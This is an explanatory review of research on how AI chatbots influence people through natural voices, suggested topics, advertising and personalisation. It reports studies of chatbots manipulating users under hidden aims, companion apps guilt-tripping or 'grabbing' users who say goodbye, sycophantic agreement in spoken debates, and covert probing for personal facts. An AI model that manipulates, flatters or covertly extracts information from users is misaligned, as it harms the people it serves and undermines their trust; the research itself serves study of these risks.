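A voice gives a chatbot cues that text lacks. Depending on the delivery, "The cheaper policy would cover you" can sound like a considered opinion or like something read off a card. But a listener can't skim, reread a sentence or click on a source. A spoken chatbot therefore may not persuade people more than a written one, and most experiments comparing the two predate today's most natural voices.

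### What makes synthetic speech sound human

Speech software can now adjust a voice's prosody, including its pitch, tempo, loudness and intonation (Feldman, 2024). In *The Voice*, Feldman cites research in which people heard lower voices as more authoritative and trustworthy, and faster speech as more confident. He argues that somebody could therefore tune a voice to win support for a candidate or a policy. *The Voice* is an opinion paper and doesn't test this idea.

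Good prosody depends on what the listener already knows. A shop assistant stresses the camera's name when a customer asks which camera has the best zoom, but stresses "zoom" when the customer asks what is special about that camera. A program that reads each sentence in isolation can easily stress the wrong word.

Timing also matters. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) reports that people take turns speaking within a fraction of a second, and that earlier voice systems couldn't respond that quickly.

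Human speech is also full of hesitations, repetitions, laughter and sighs. When Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues prepared scam calls for an experiment in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), they had to write each "uh" and "um" into the script because commercial speech programs didn't produce them on their own. Some newer systems do. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) describes Dessa, a voice model from the American company Block that laughs mid-sentence and murmurs along while the other person talks. It learned only from recordings of human conversation. Block picked the demonstrations by hand, so Dessa may be less convincing in ordinary use.

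### What full-duplex systems changed

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's voice systems. In the first, one model turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply and a third model read it aloud. Replies were slow, and information got lost between the models. For example, "I'm fine" looks the same in a transcript whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. The second generation used a single model that handled sound directly but still had to wait for its turn. A small separate model, the turn detector, detected silence, so the assistant might interrupt a user who paused to think.

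The third generation, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can wait while someone thinks, and say "mhmm" while they talk. It passes harder questions to a larger model and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back.

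OpenAI presents the "mhmm" as a way to let users know that ChatGPT is following along. But the model that murmurs isn't the one that works out the answer to a hard question, so an attentive murmur is poor evidence that a careful answer is on its way. (Natale would probably count this as banal deception.)

In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, people strongly preferred GPT‑Live‑1 to its predecessor. They judged how pleasant and natural the conversations were, not whether they believed what they heard. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, though Dictation only turns speech into text. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced in September 2026 that other developers could use the model, so similar voices can now appear in other companies' apps.

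### Can listeners still tell?

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest listening study so far. In an online game, 1,768 people heard English clips, about half of them real, and decided whether each was real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings.

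Players caught about 75% of the fake voices from one older type of system, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. They also called 36% of real voices fake, so they were not much good at telling commercial voices from real ones. Practice with immediate feedback helped a little, raising accuracy from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand also helped only slightly.

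Clones of real people's voices are harder to recognise as artificial than invented voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used one company's software to clone 40 speakers, from about four minutes of recordings each, and to invent another 40 voices. Fifty listeners labelled 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices as human.

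In a separate experiment, listeners rated how trustworthy the voices sounded before learning that some were artificial. The invented voices scored 57.9 out of 100 and the real ones 53.8, although the same listeners later rated the invented ones much less real. The gap is small, but it doesn't fit the idea that people trust a voice because it sounds human. The invented voices also sounded more dominant (58.1 versus 40.4), so they may have sounded like practised speakers. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, so the experiment doesn't test how those cues affect trust.

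Bhatti and colleagues played 22 participants the openings of scam calls, in human and AI versions with the same "uh"s. Participants classified only 37.5% of them correctly as human or AI, which is worse than guessing. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotional tone, which the AI versions also had. The calls used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so one human speaker's stiff reading could account for much of the result.

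Context can also help a synthetic voice pass as human. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* suggests that a calm AI voice may seem more human when it reads a mindfulness exercise, where people expect a calm voice.

Croucher calls the robotic voice a safety feature because people who heard it used to know at once that they were talking to a machine. Its loss matters most on the phone, when a machine calls without identifying itself. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that it is a machine, so a natural voice can influence them only by adding something to the words.

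### Hearing advice instead of reading it

In the 1990s, Reeves and Nass found that recorded voices produced no stronger social response than text. *Is voice really persuasive?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compared voice and text assistants in a preregistered experiment with 450 people. Participants found the text assistant more human-like. This fits Natale's point about low definition, since text leaves more to the imagination than a voice.

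*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) suggests that the quality of the voice may explain why earlier comparisons gave mixed results. In this experiment, 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera using text, a standard synthetic voice, or a voice whose prosody matched what the person already knew. The matched voice gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did. The researchers attribute this to the agent seeming more human-like and its advice seeming more personal. But the experiment didn't vary these impressions directly, so it can't show that they caused the effect, and the matched voice may also have been easier to follow. A better opinion of the brand also doesn't necessarily lead people to buy the camera.

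*Believing Anthropomorphism*, the 2024 experiment that also tested the word "I", compared text alone with text plus speech. People who got both found the system more human-like and its information more accurate. This is fairly direct evidence that a voice can make claims more believable. However, the effect may have come from taking in each answer twice, by hearing and reading it, rather than from the human quality of the voice.

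A newer study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), found that AI models could change people's minds in both text and audio. Only 24 people took part in the audio version, and they could see a transcript, so the study can't establish whether text or audio is more persuasive.

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, speech might persuade less well than text. At 150 words a minute, a typical reply from the text AI that beat expert debaters would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would sit through several of them. A spoken chatbot therefore has to say less, and its voice would need to make up for the missing facts before it gave any advantage. Researchers would have to give readers and listeners the same words to measure the effect of the voice alone, and the same amount of time to measure the effect of the product.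 These two comparisons could easily have opposite results.

### 123,946 sales calls

There is far more data on which kinds of voice work best. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls. The experiments found no evidence that any one voice is generally preferred.

The chatbot's affirmative statements were more persuasive than its questions or rhetorical phrasings. In an invented example, "This plan saves you ten pounds a month" would be more persuasive than "Would you like to save ten pounds a month?" or "Who doesn't want to save ten pounds a month?" A text chatbot could use the same wording.

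Gentle and stern tones of voice both did better than a coquettish one, which suggests that an ingratiating manner can put customers off. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. These effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the level of the city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend.

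The abstract ranks the voices but doesn't give the size of the differences, and with this many calls even a tiny difference could be statistically significant. Some of the variations between customers may also be due to chance, since comparing enough groups will turn up a few differences that way. A company would probably do best to test voices on its own customers, which would make the choice of voice a form of adaptive learning.

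All of these calls used a voice, so the experiments can't show whether speech sells better than text. They also didn't compare how human the voices sounded, since a stern voice and a gentle one can both sound fully human.

### A spoken argument about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied persuasion in longer spoken conversations. They recruited 616 people to match the British population by sex and political affiliation. Each person gave their view of feminism before and after the conversation, on an 11-point scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far).

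Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. In one, the model was instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and in another that it had gone too far. In the third, it had no position to defend. The fourth group, the control, recorded a short statement of their own views without talking to an AI. The researchers did not instruct the model to persuade anyone, and it had to keep to its position only as long as that position was tenable.

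The conversations were speech-only, and people could interrupt the chatbot. Frantzi and colleagues call the set-up full-duplex, but it connected a language model to separate speech software, so it was less fluid than a system such as GPT-Live.

| Position given to the model | Shift in opinion compared with control | Conversations in which it gave evidence | Conversations in which it engaged with the user's reasons | Conversations rated sycophantic |
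|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 52% | 87% |
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 74% | 98% |

Each version with a position moved people towards that position, but the "not far enough" version moved them two and a half times as far. The version without a position also moved people towards "not far enough", by 0.37 points, so a chatbot can shift opinions even when nobody has told it what to argue. Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o leaned towards "not far enough" by default and argued better when its instructions matched that leaning.

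The transcripts fit this explanation. When the model had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%, both much more often than in the other versions. It took up the reasons of 92% of users who agreed with it, but only 24% of those who disagreed. However, Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments for that position may be scarcer. Participants may also have felt pressure to give a progressive answer. And the control group only made a brief recording, so part of the 0.37-point shift could come from spending ten minutes on the subject.

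Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the 452 transcripts and agreed with a human coder on about 92% of judgements in a test sample of 19. It counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion without seriously challenging it, for example by surrounding each disagreement with so much praise that it was barely noticeable. Nearly all the conversations met this definition.

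People who had a sycophantic conversation felt that the model agreed with them more, felt better about the exchange and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift measurably more than other participants' opinions. Participants also found all three versions about equally persuasive, although the actual shifts in opinion differed a lot. People seem to be poor judges of how much a chatbot has influenced them.

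The finding that sycophancy was not linked to opinion change is tentative. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so the comparison group was small. The margin of error allows for an effect of nearly half a point in either direction, which is larger than the entire shift produced by the version without a position. Frantzi and colleagues also observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, so experiments that deliberately vary it are a better test.

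The experiment had no text arm, which is its biggest limitation for judging the effect of the voice. It shows that a chatbot can change opinions in speech, but not that the voice contributed. The largest shift would be about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, close to the effect of the information prompt in the British text experiments, but the issues, participants and instructions all differed. The study also covers only one topic and one model, since retired, and measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

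### Feeling safe and making choices

A pleasant voice might influence people by changing only their opinion of the assistant. University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports a 2026 study in which human-like vocal qualities made people enjoy a voice assistant more. That enjoyment made them see less security risk and feel less inclined to stop using it. *Navigating the new era of commerce* (Calahorra-Candao, 2024) links human-like voice assistants to users' sense of safety when shopping by voice.

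A friendly voice doesn't reduce the data a smart speaker collects, so if the voice makes the owner worry less, the owner has become less careful for no good reason. However, people who aren't worried about an assistant are freer to enjoy it, which could explain part of the link between enjoyment and feeling secure.

In an older experiment, reported in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people an online scenario with a recommendation from a smart speaker, a voice on a phone or text on a phone. The smart speaker raised the most concern about security. This need not contradict the Kansas result, because the experiment compared devices and ways of communicating, whereas the Kansas study concerns how human a voice sounds. People may worry more about a microphone in the kitchen than about text on a phone, and a more natural voice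 may still reduce that worry.

Voice may also affect what people choose. Mateusz Dubiel, Anastasia Sergeeva and Luis Leiva at the University of Luxembourg studied voice fidelity, roughly how closely a synthetic voice resembles natural speech. According to *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users* in Communications of the ACM, they concluded in 2024 that modern synthetic voices directly affect users' decisions and asked whether this could be a deceptive pattern.

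Suppose an assistant reads out two phone contracts, the expensive one in a lively, natural voice and the cheap one in a flat voice. Every word may be true, and the customer may not notice the difference in voice, but the company has tilted the choice in its own favour. If it used the lively voice for both, the voice would no longer tilt the choice. A natural voice is therefore not a deceptive pattern in itself, and a rule against natural voices would target the voice rather than its selective use. Communications of the ACM also says that designers already use vocal cues to steer people towards particular products and political candidates, but it doesn't name a product that does this.

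## Can a chatbot steer people by choosing what to talk about?

Choosing which two phone contracts an assistant reads out is an example of topic suggestion, the second lever. A company could use it without making a false statement or changing the assistant's voice, so a customer on guard against sales talk might not notice it.

### Where the suggestions appear

Chatbots can suggest topics at any point in a conversation, as in these invented examples.

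| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Opening prompt | A bank's chatbot greets visitors with a button marked "How much could I borrow?" |
| Suggested follow-up | Under an answer about hotels in Rome, a button offers "Which ones have a pool?" |
| Closing question | A reply about repotting a fern ends with "Shall I suggest a plant food?" |
| Unprompted message | A companion app writes at 9 pm to ask whether the user has had dinner |
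| Reply to a goodbye | The same app answers "Already? I haven't told you my news" |

Companies can also sell these suggestions. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced that paid opening prompts would become generally available in the United States on 25 March 2026. They appear in shopping results and on product pages, and clicking one may open a chat with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Amazon enrols existing advertising campaigns automatically and charges by the click. In July it began extending the prompts to other websites, giving "What hair types is this best for?" as an example of what shoppers might see there. AI generates the questions from the product page, the brand's own store and campaign data, but a shopper could easily assume that other customers often ask them.

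Few people may click on sponsored prompts. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI* describes a midsized seller whose sponsored prompts got 88 clicks, compared with 500,000 for all its Amazon ads. This is only one seller, though, and shoppers can read a prompt without clicking on it.

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried selling suggested follow-up questions to advertisers in 2024, according to the consultancy Artefact. It has since retreated from advertising. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots turn to ads as costs mount* attributes the retreat to consumers' concerns.

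### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI, by contrast, began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", as Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) notes. By 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ads in more than 40 countries and revenue running at a billion dollars a year. Only people on the Free and Go plans see the ads.

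OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules of the original test. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. It labels each ad, separates it visually from the answer and promises that ads don't influence answers. The rules bar ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that a language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation.

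If OpenAI keeps its promise, ads are matched to the conversation without influencing it. The company still earns more when people talk about things that advertisers sell, which gives it a reason to let ChatGPT drift towards those subjects. That incentive isn't evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders would find such drift much harder to spot than a paid sentence in an answer.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an ad chat with an agent that a business sponsors. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that the test covers some American advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers. This protects the answers, but a user in the sponsored chat is asking for advice from a chatbot whose sponsor wants to make a sale. In October, OpenAI's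 *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads, which can appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

According to Lapis (2026), a guide for advertisers, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews were also selling ads on 23 October 2026, while Claude, Meta AI and the Gemini app were not.

### How a choice of topic might change minds

A chatbot might steer people through agenda setting, which means influencing what they consider when they decide. OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria". Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which car to buy, and it asks about boot space, safety and range but never mentions insurance. She may weigh those factors sensibly and still buy a car she can't afford to insure.

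A car buyer might think of insurance on her own, but a chatbot's questions may make this less likely. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI assistant shift from recalling ideas to judging and building on the assistant's suggestions. Car buyers may do something similar, though the study was about writing.

A question can also take a claim for granted. "What hair types is this best for?" assumes that the shampoo is good for somebody's hair, whereas "Is this any better than a cheaper one?" leaves that open. Someone counting factual claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the British study, would probably find none in either question. Many suggested questions are harmless in this respect because they assume almost nothing, such as another of Amazon's examples, about how long a bottle lasts.

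The third mechanism is longer exposure. Each extra turn lets a chatbot present more facts and arguments, and gives the company another chance to show an ad or learn something about the user.

The evidence that suggesting topics influences people is largely indirect. In some of the main experiments, the software supplied arguments along with the topics. In others, the researchers measured how long people stayed but not what they came to think. Researchers could isolate the effect of suggested questions by giving everyone the same answers, varying only the questions on the buttons, and then measuring what people believe or buy.

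### Writing assistants that lean one way

Autocomplete can suggest an idea before the writer has thought of one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own attitudes.

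People who wrote with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). This could partly be laziness, since accepting a suggestion saves typing. Writers also gave their own views in a survey, which is more telling, and those with the biased assistant were significantly more likely to share its opinion.

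The same research group then tested more divisive issues. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a March 2026 Science News article on the published version. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position.

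*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12.5 points on a 0–100 scale. That is more than the 8 to 11 points that chatbots in the British study achieved by arguing their case. However, the issues and measures were too different for a close comparison.

According to the summary, opinions also shifted when people did not accept the suggested text. This makes it less likely that writers simply persuaded themselves by presenting an argument as their own. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to change their views. But the writers chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who declined may have differed from the rest in other ways.

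Williams-Ceci and colleagues report that most participants did not notice the bias. Each suggestion may look reasonable by itself, and a writer who judges them one at a time has little reason to ask whether they all favor the same view.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of topic choice, because a suggestion such as "The death penalty risks killing innocent people" both raises a topic and argues a point. An assistant that only suggested writing about wrongful convictions might have had a smaller effect, or none.

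### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a chatbot with an undisclosed aim could change people's beliefs while advising them. Each of the 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain picked an everyday question and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again.

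| What the participant asked about | Harmful hidden aim | Belief the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling lonely | Make the user more dependent on the chatbot | AI can provide emotional support |
| Whether to trust companies with personal data | Get the user to give up privacy | Companies generally act in users' best interests |
| Whether to start investing | Serve a commercial interest | Investing more is generally beneficial, even at high risk |

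The assistant had six versions. Two had a harmful aim, two had a "prosocial" aim meant to benefit the user, and two had no hidden aim. One version in each pair drew on a profile of the participant. The researchers prompted the four versions with hidden aims, including the prosocial ones, to use manipulative tactics. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but learned about its aim only afterwards.

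When the assistant had a harmful aim, the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.01). If 40% of a comparison group moved that way, about 57% of the people with a harmful assistant would. The ratio doesn't measure how far people moved.

Shen and colleagues also report an average change of 15.7 points, but this figure does not isolate the effect of manipulation. It ignores direction, so a move from 40 to 60 and a move from 60 to 40 both count as 20. It also includes participants whose assistant had no hidden aim. A smaller study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found a similar average of 15.8, which has the same limitation.

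The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the initial rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, depending on the model. This is well above chance, but the predictions were not very useful for individuals. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the size of the average change, and Llama 3.1 did worse, at 16.6.

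Existing tools for detecting manipulation did not predict how far beliefs moved. Nearly all their correlations with the size of the change were close to zero, and the highest, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.14. Shen and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulative language and predicting belief change are different tasks. The test was harsh because it counted changes in either direction and included conversations with no manipulation to detect. Still, a company that screens its chatbot's replies for guilt trips and false urgency can't assume it has caught everything that changes users' beliefs.

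The assistants could flatter, frighten and argue as well as change the subject, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of topic contributed. The lonely participants are probably the clearest case of topic choice. An assistant with the harmful aim could steer a conversation about having no one to talk to towards its own usefulness, whereas a friend might have asked about neighbours or old colleagues. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which assistants with hidden aims influenced people's decisions.

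A chatbot can steer people without a hidden aim. For example, the voice version of GPT-4o shifted opinions about feminism even when it had no position to argue for.

### "Before you go"

Many companion apps earn money from ads, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their makers gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye explicitly in 11% to 23% of the conversations, and more often in long ones. An app can therefore often detect that someone is about to leave.

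The researchers audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers classified them.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
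| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% across the first five apps, or 31.2% including Flourish. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

Flourish, a wellness app, belongs to a public benefit corporation and had no paid extras at the time. Its score shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. The other apps' scores don't show that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of Character.ai's characters. Someone may have written a possessive boyfriend character because other users enjoy that kind of character. This explanation fits Replika less well because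 it offers a single companion.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply came from one of six categories, chosen at random. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages, average | Further time, average |
|---|---|---|
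| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says she exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Protests that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that she didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The multiple is so high because people who received a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the "one more thing" hook gained about three messages and 82 seconds.

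The hook worked through curiosity. Every reply to it that the researchers read showed curiosity, with answers such as "Sure what is it?" The more demanding tactics seemed to work partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. Many users replied only to be polite. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the users said again that they were leaving.

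A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The begging and the grabbed arm made them much more likely to say they would quit. People saw the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it did not have this effect, so a company that wanted to keep users talking would have little commercial reason to give it up.

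The hook is the test closest to pure topic suggestion, since it contains no argument and doesn't even name a topic. It shows that a chatbot can prolong a conversation by hinting that there is more to say. But the researchers measured time and messages, not beliefs or purchases, so the result doesn't show whether an extra minute and a half makes anyone easier to persuade. The participants were also paid volunteers who said goodbye because the study told them to.

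### Small talk with a purpose

A chatbot can also choose topics to learn something about the user. *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (Sato, Baba and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models could find out a particular fact about a user while chatting about a subject the user likes. The researchers had helpful uses in mind, such as asking older people about their appetite during casual conversation and passing the answers to doctors who diagnose dementia.

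In one example, the user wants to talk about fishing and the system needs to know whether he is particular about audio equipment. It reaches that subject by moving from the boredom of waiting for a bite to the music people play to pass the time. To succeed, a system had to get the answer within eight turns without saying anything that outside readers would find abrupt.

| Who asked | Got the answer | Got it without an abrupt remark |
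|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 0% |
| Human | 88% | 12% |

The models usually got the information, but clumsily, and the humans were no smoother than GPT-4o. A fairly simple addition seems to have helped, even with these 2024 models. Sato and colleagues had a second model check each reply for abruptness so that the first could rewrite it, and they told the system to stop probing once it had the information. About 20% of the 450 chats they collected this way succeeded, though they judged these chats somewhat differently from the earlier ones.

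The users were playing assigned characters, so they had no secrets to protect. A real person might be more guarded about debts or an illness than about headphones. But an abrupt question still gets an answer most of the time, and a company that wants the information for advertising may not care how smoothly its chatbot asks.

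## Does adapting to the user increase influence?

Adaptive learning, the third lever, has a personal form and a general one. In the personal form, a chatbot can use information about someone's debts or illness in its next reply. In the general form, a company trains a chatbot on what many users have liked. The two forms need separate tests because a chatbot with no information about a particular user may still have learned to tell people they are right, which most people enjoy hearing.

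### Debating an opponent with a personal profile

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran the best-known test of whether personal profiles make an opponent more persuasive. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to choose convincing arguments. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which took about ten minutes.

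GPT-4 with personal data about the people it debated was more persuasive than human opponents without such data. People who debated it had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view (plausible range 26% to 161%). For example, if 40% of the people who debated a human ended above a given level of agreement, about 55% of those who debated GPT-4 with the data would. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the data than without it.

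This comparison mixes the effect of the data with the effect of facing GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect, and Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant advantage for the version with data. They withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) puts the odds 49% higher with personal data, but the plausible range runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. Only about 150 people faced each version, so the experiment can't show whether the data helped. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that predates the correction, counts the debates as a success for personalisation.

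### A chatbot that argued against the experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), who also tested warm answers to quiz questions, tested personal references in *Personalized to Persuade*. They invented a flood-barrier project so that none of their 407 British participants would already have an opinion about it. Participants read that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. They said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After questioning an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

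The assistant had four versions, all with the same prewritten arguments. Some said they would use the participant's background to explain things, then drew analogies from that person's job, studies or hobbies. For example, a keen baker might read that the budget was like buying flour for cakes nobody had ordered. Some versions also had a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts, points | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget | Trust in its honesty, 1–7 |
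|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 | 60% | 5.1 |
| Neutral, personal references | 4.4 | 54% | 4.8 |
| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 | 58% | 4.9 |
| Warm, personal references | 8.2 | 56% | 4.8 |

The assistant with neither warmth nor personal references was the most persuasive. Adding only one of these reduced its effect by more than seven points. Adding both reduced it much less, and that difference could be due to chance.

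Yazan and colleagues suggested several explanations but did not test them. The analogies made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. But the warm answers grew by the same amount and became no less persuasive, so length can't fully explain the drop. Personal references may also seem odd from an assistant with a neutral tone. The pattern needs to be replicated before designers rely on it, since chance alone would produce drops this large about once in forty tries.

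The results for reliance were different. After the chat, 57% of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. The version of the assistant made no clear difference, but with about seventy initial approvers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. Some of the switching may have had little to do with the assistant's arguments, because its answers ended by encouraging people to re-evaluate the budget, and there was no control group that decided twice without talking to it.

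Neither warmth nor personal references clearly changed trust. People who rated the assistant as honest and unbiased were more likely to reject the budget, but they gave these ratings after deciding, so the decision may have influenced their trust. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's honesty less but followed its advice more often.

### Why the studies disagree

In the large British political study, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average. The 81% increase in odds in the debates came from comparing a personalised AI with humans, whereas the British study compared personalised and ordinary versions of the same AI. On that second comparison, the debate results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one, so they don't contradict the British result.

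Personalisation can also look effective when a study doesn't compare it with an unpersonalised chatbot. Yazan and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation appeared to be a chatbot's most effective strategy across three political experiments. When Lin and colleagues added a group that talked to an unpersonalised chatbot, they found no significant difference.

The kind of tailoring probably also matters. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages written for people's demographic groups were no more persuasive than general ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that their result may be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring. Tailoring to psychological profiles has done better. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues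 report that across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, ChatGPT messages matched to such profiles had more influence than unmatched ones.

Those were single messages, where a profile probably helps more than it does in a conversation. If a chatbot is arguing for a new tax and a 60-year-old nurse objects that it would reduce her pension, her objection tells the chatbot more than her age and occupation would, and an "unpersonalised" chatbot can respond to it too. The debate format may also have made a profile more useful, because GPT-4 had to keep each contribution to one or two sentences, so choosing the right argument mattered more than it would for a chatbot that can give twenty.

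Adapting the content of an argument to the user may increase influence more than adapting its style. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI's advice in two of three tasks when its explanations matched their own criteria for the decision. The dialogues about conspiracy theories fit this, since the AI responded to each person's own reasons. But in another experiment they cite, people relied less on language models that wrote in the dialect of their own social group.

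*Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation helps and by how much, rather than whether it can help at all, because a persuader with personal data has more options than one without it. This argument holds for an ideal persuader, who would ignore unhelpful data. But the flood-barrier assistant had to mention people's hobbies whether or not it helped, and a commercial chatbot may also bring up personal details at the wrong moment.

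### What memory adds

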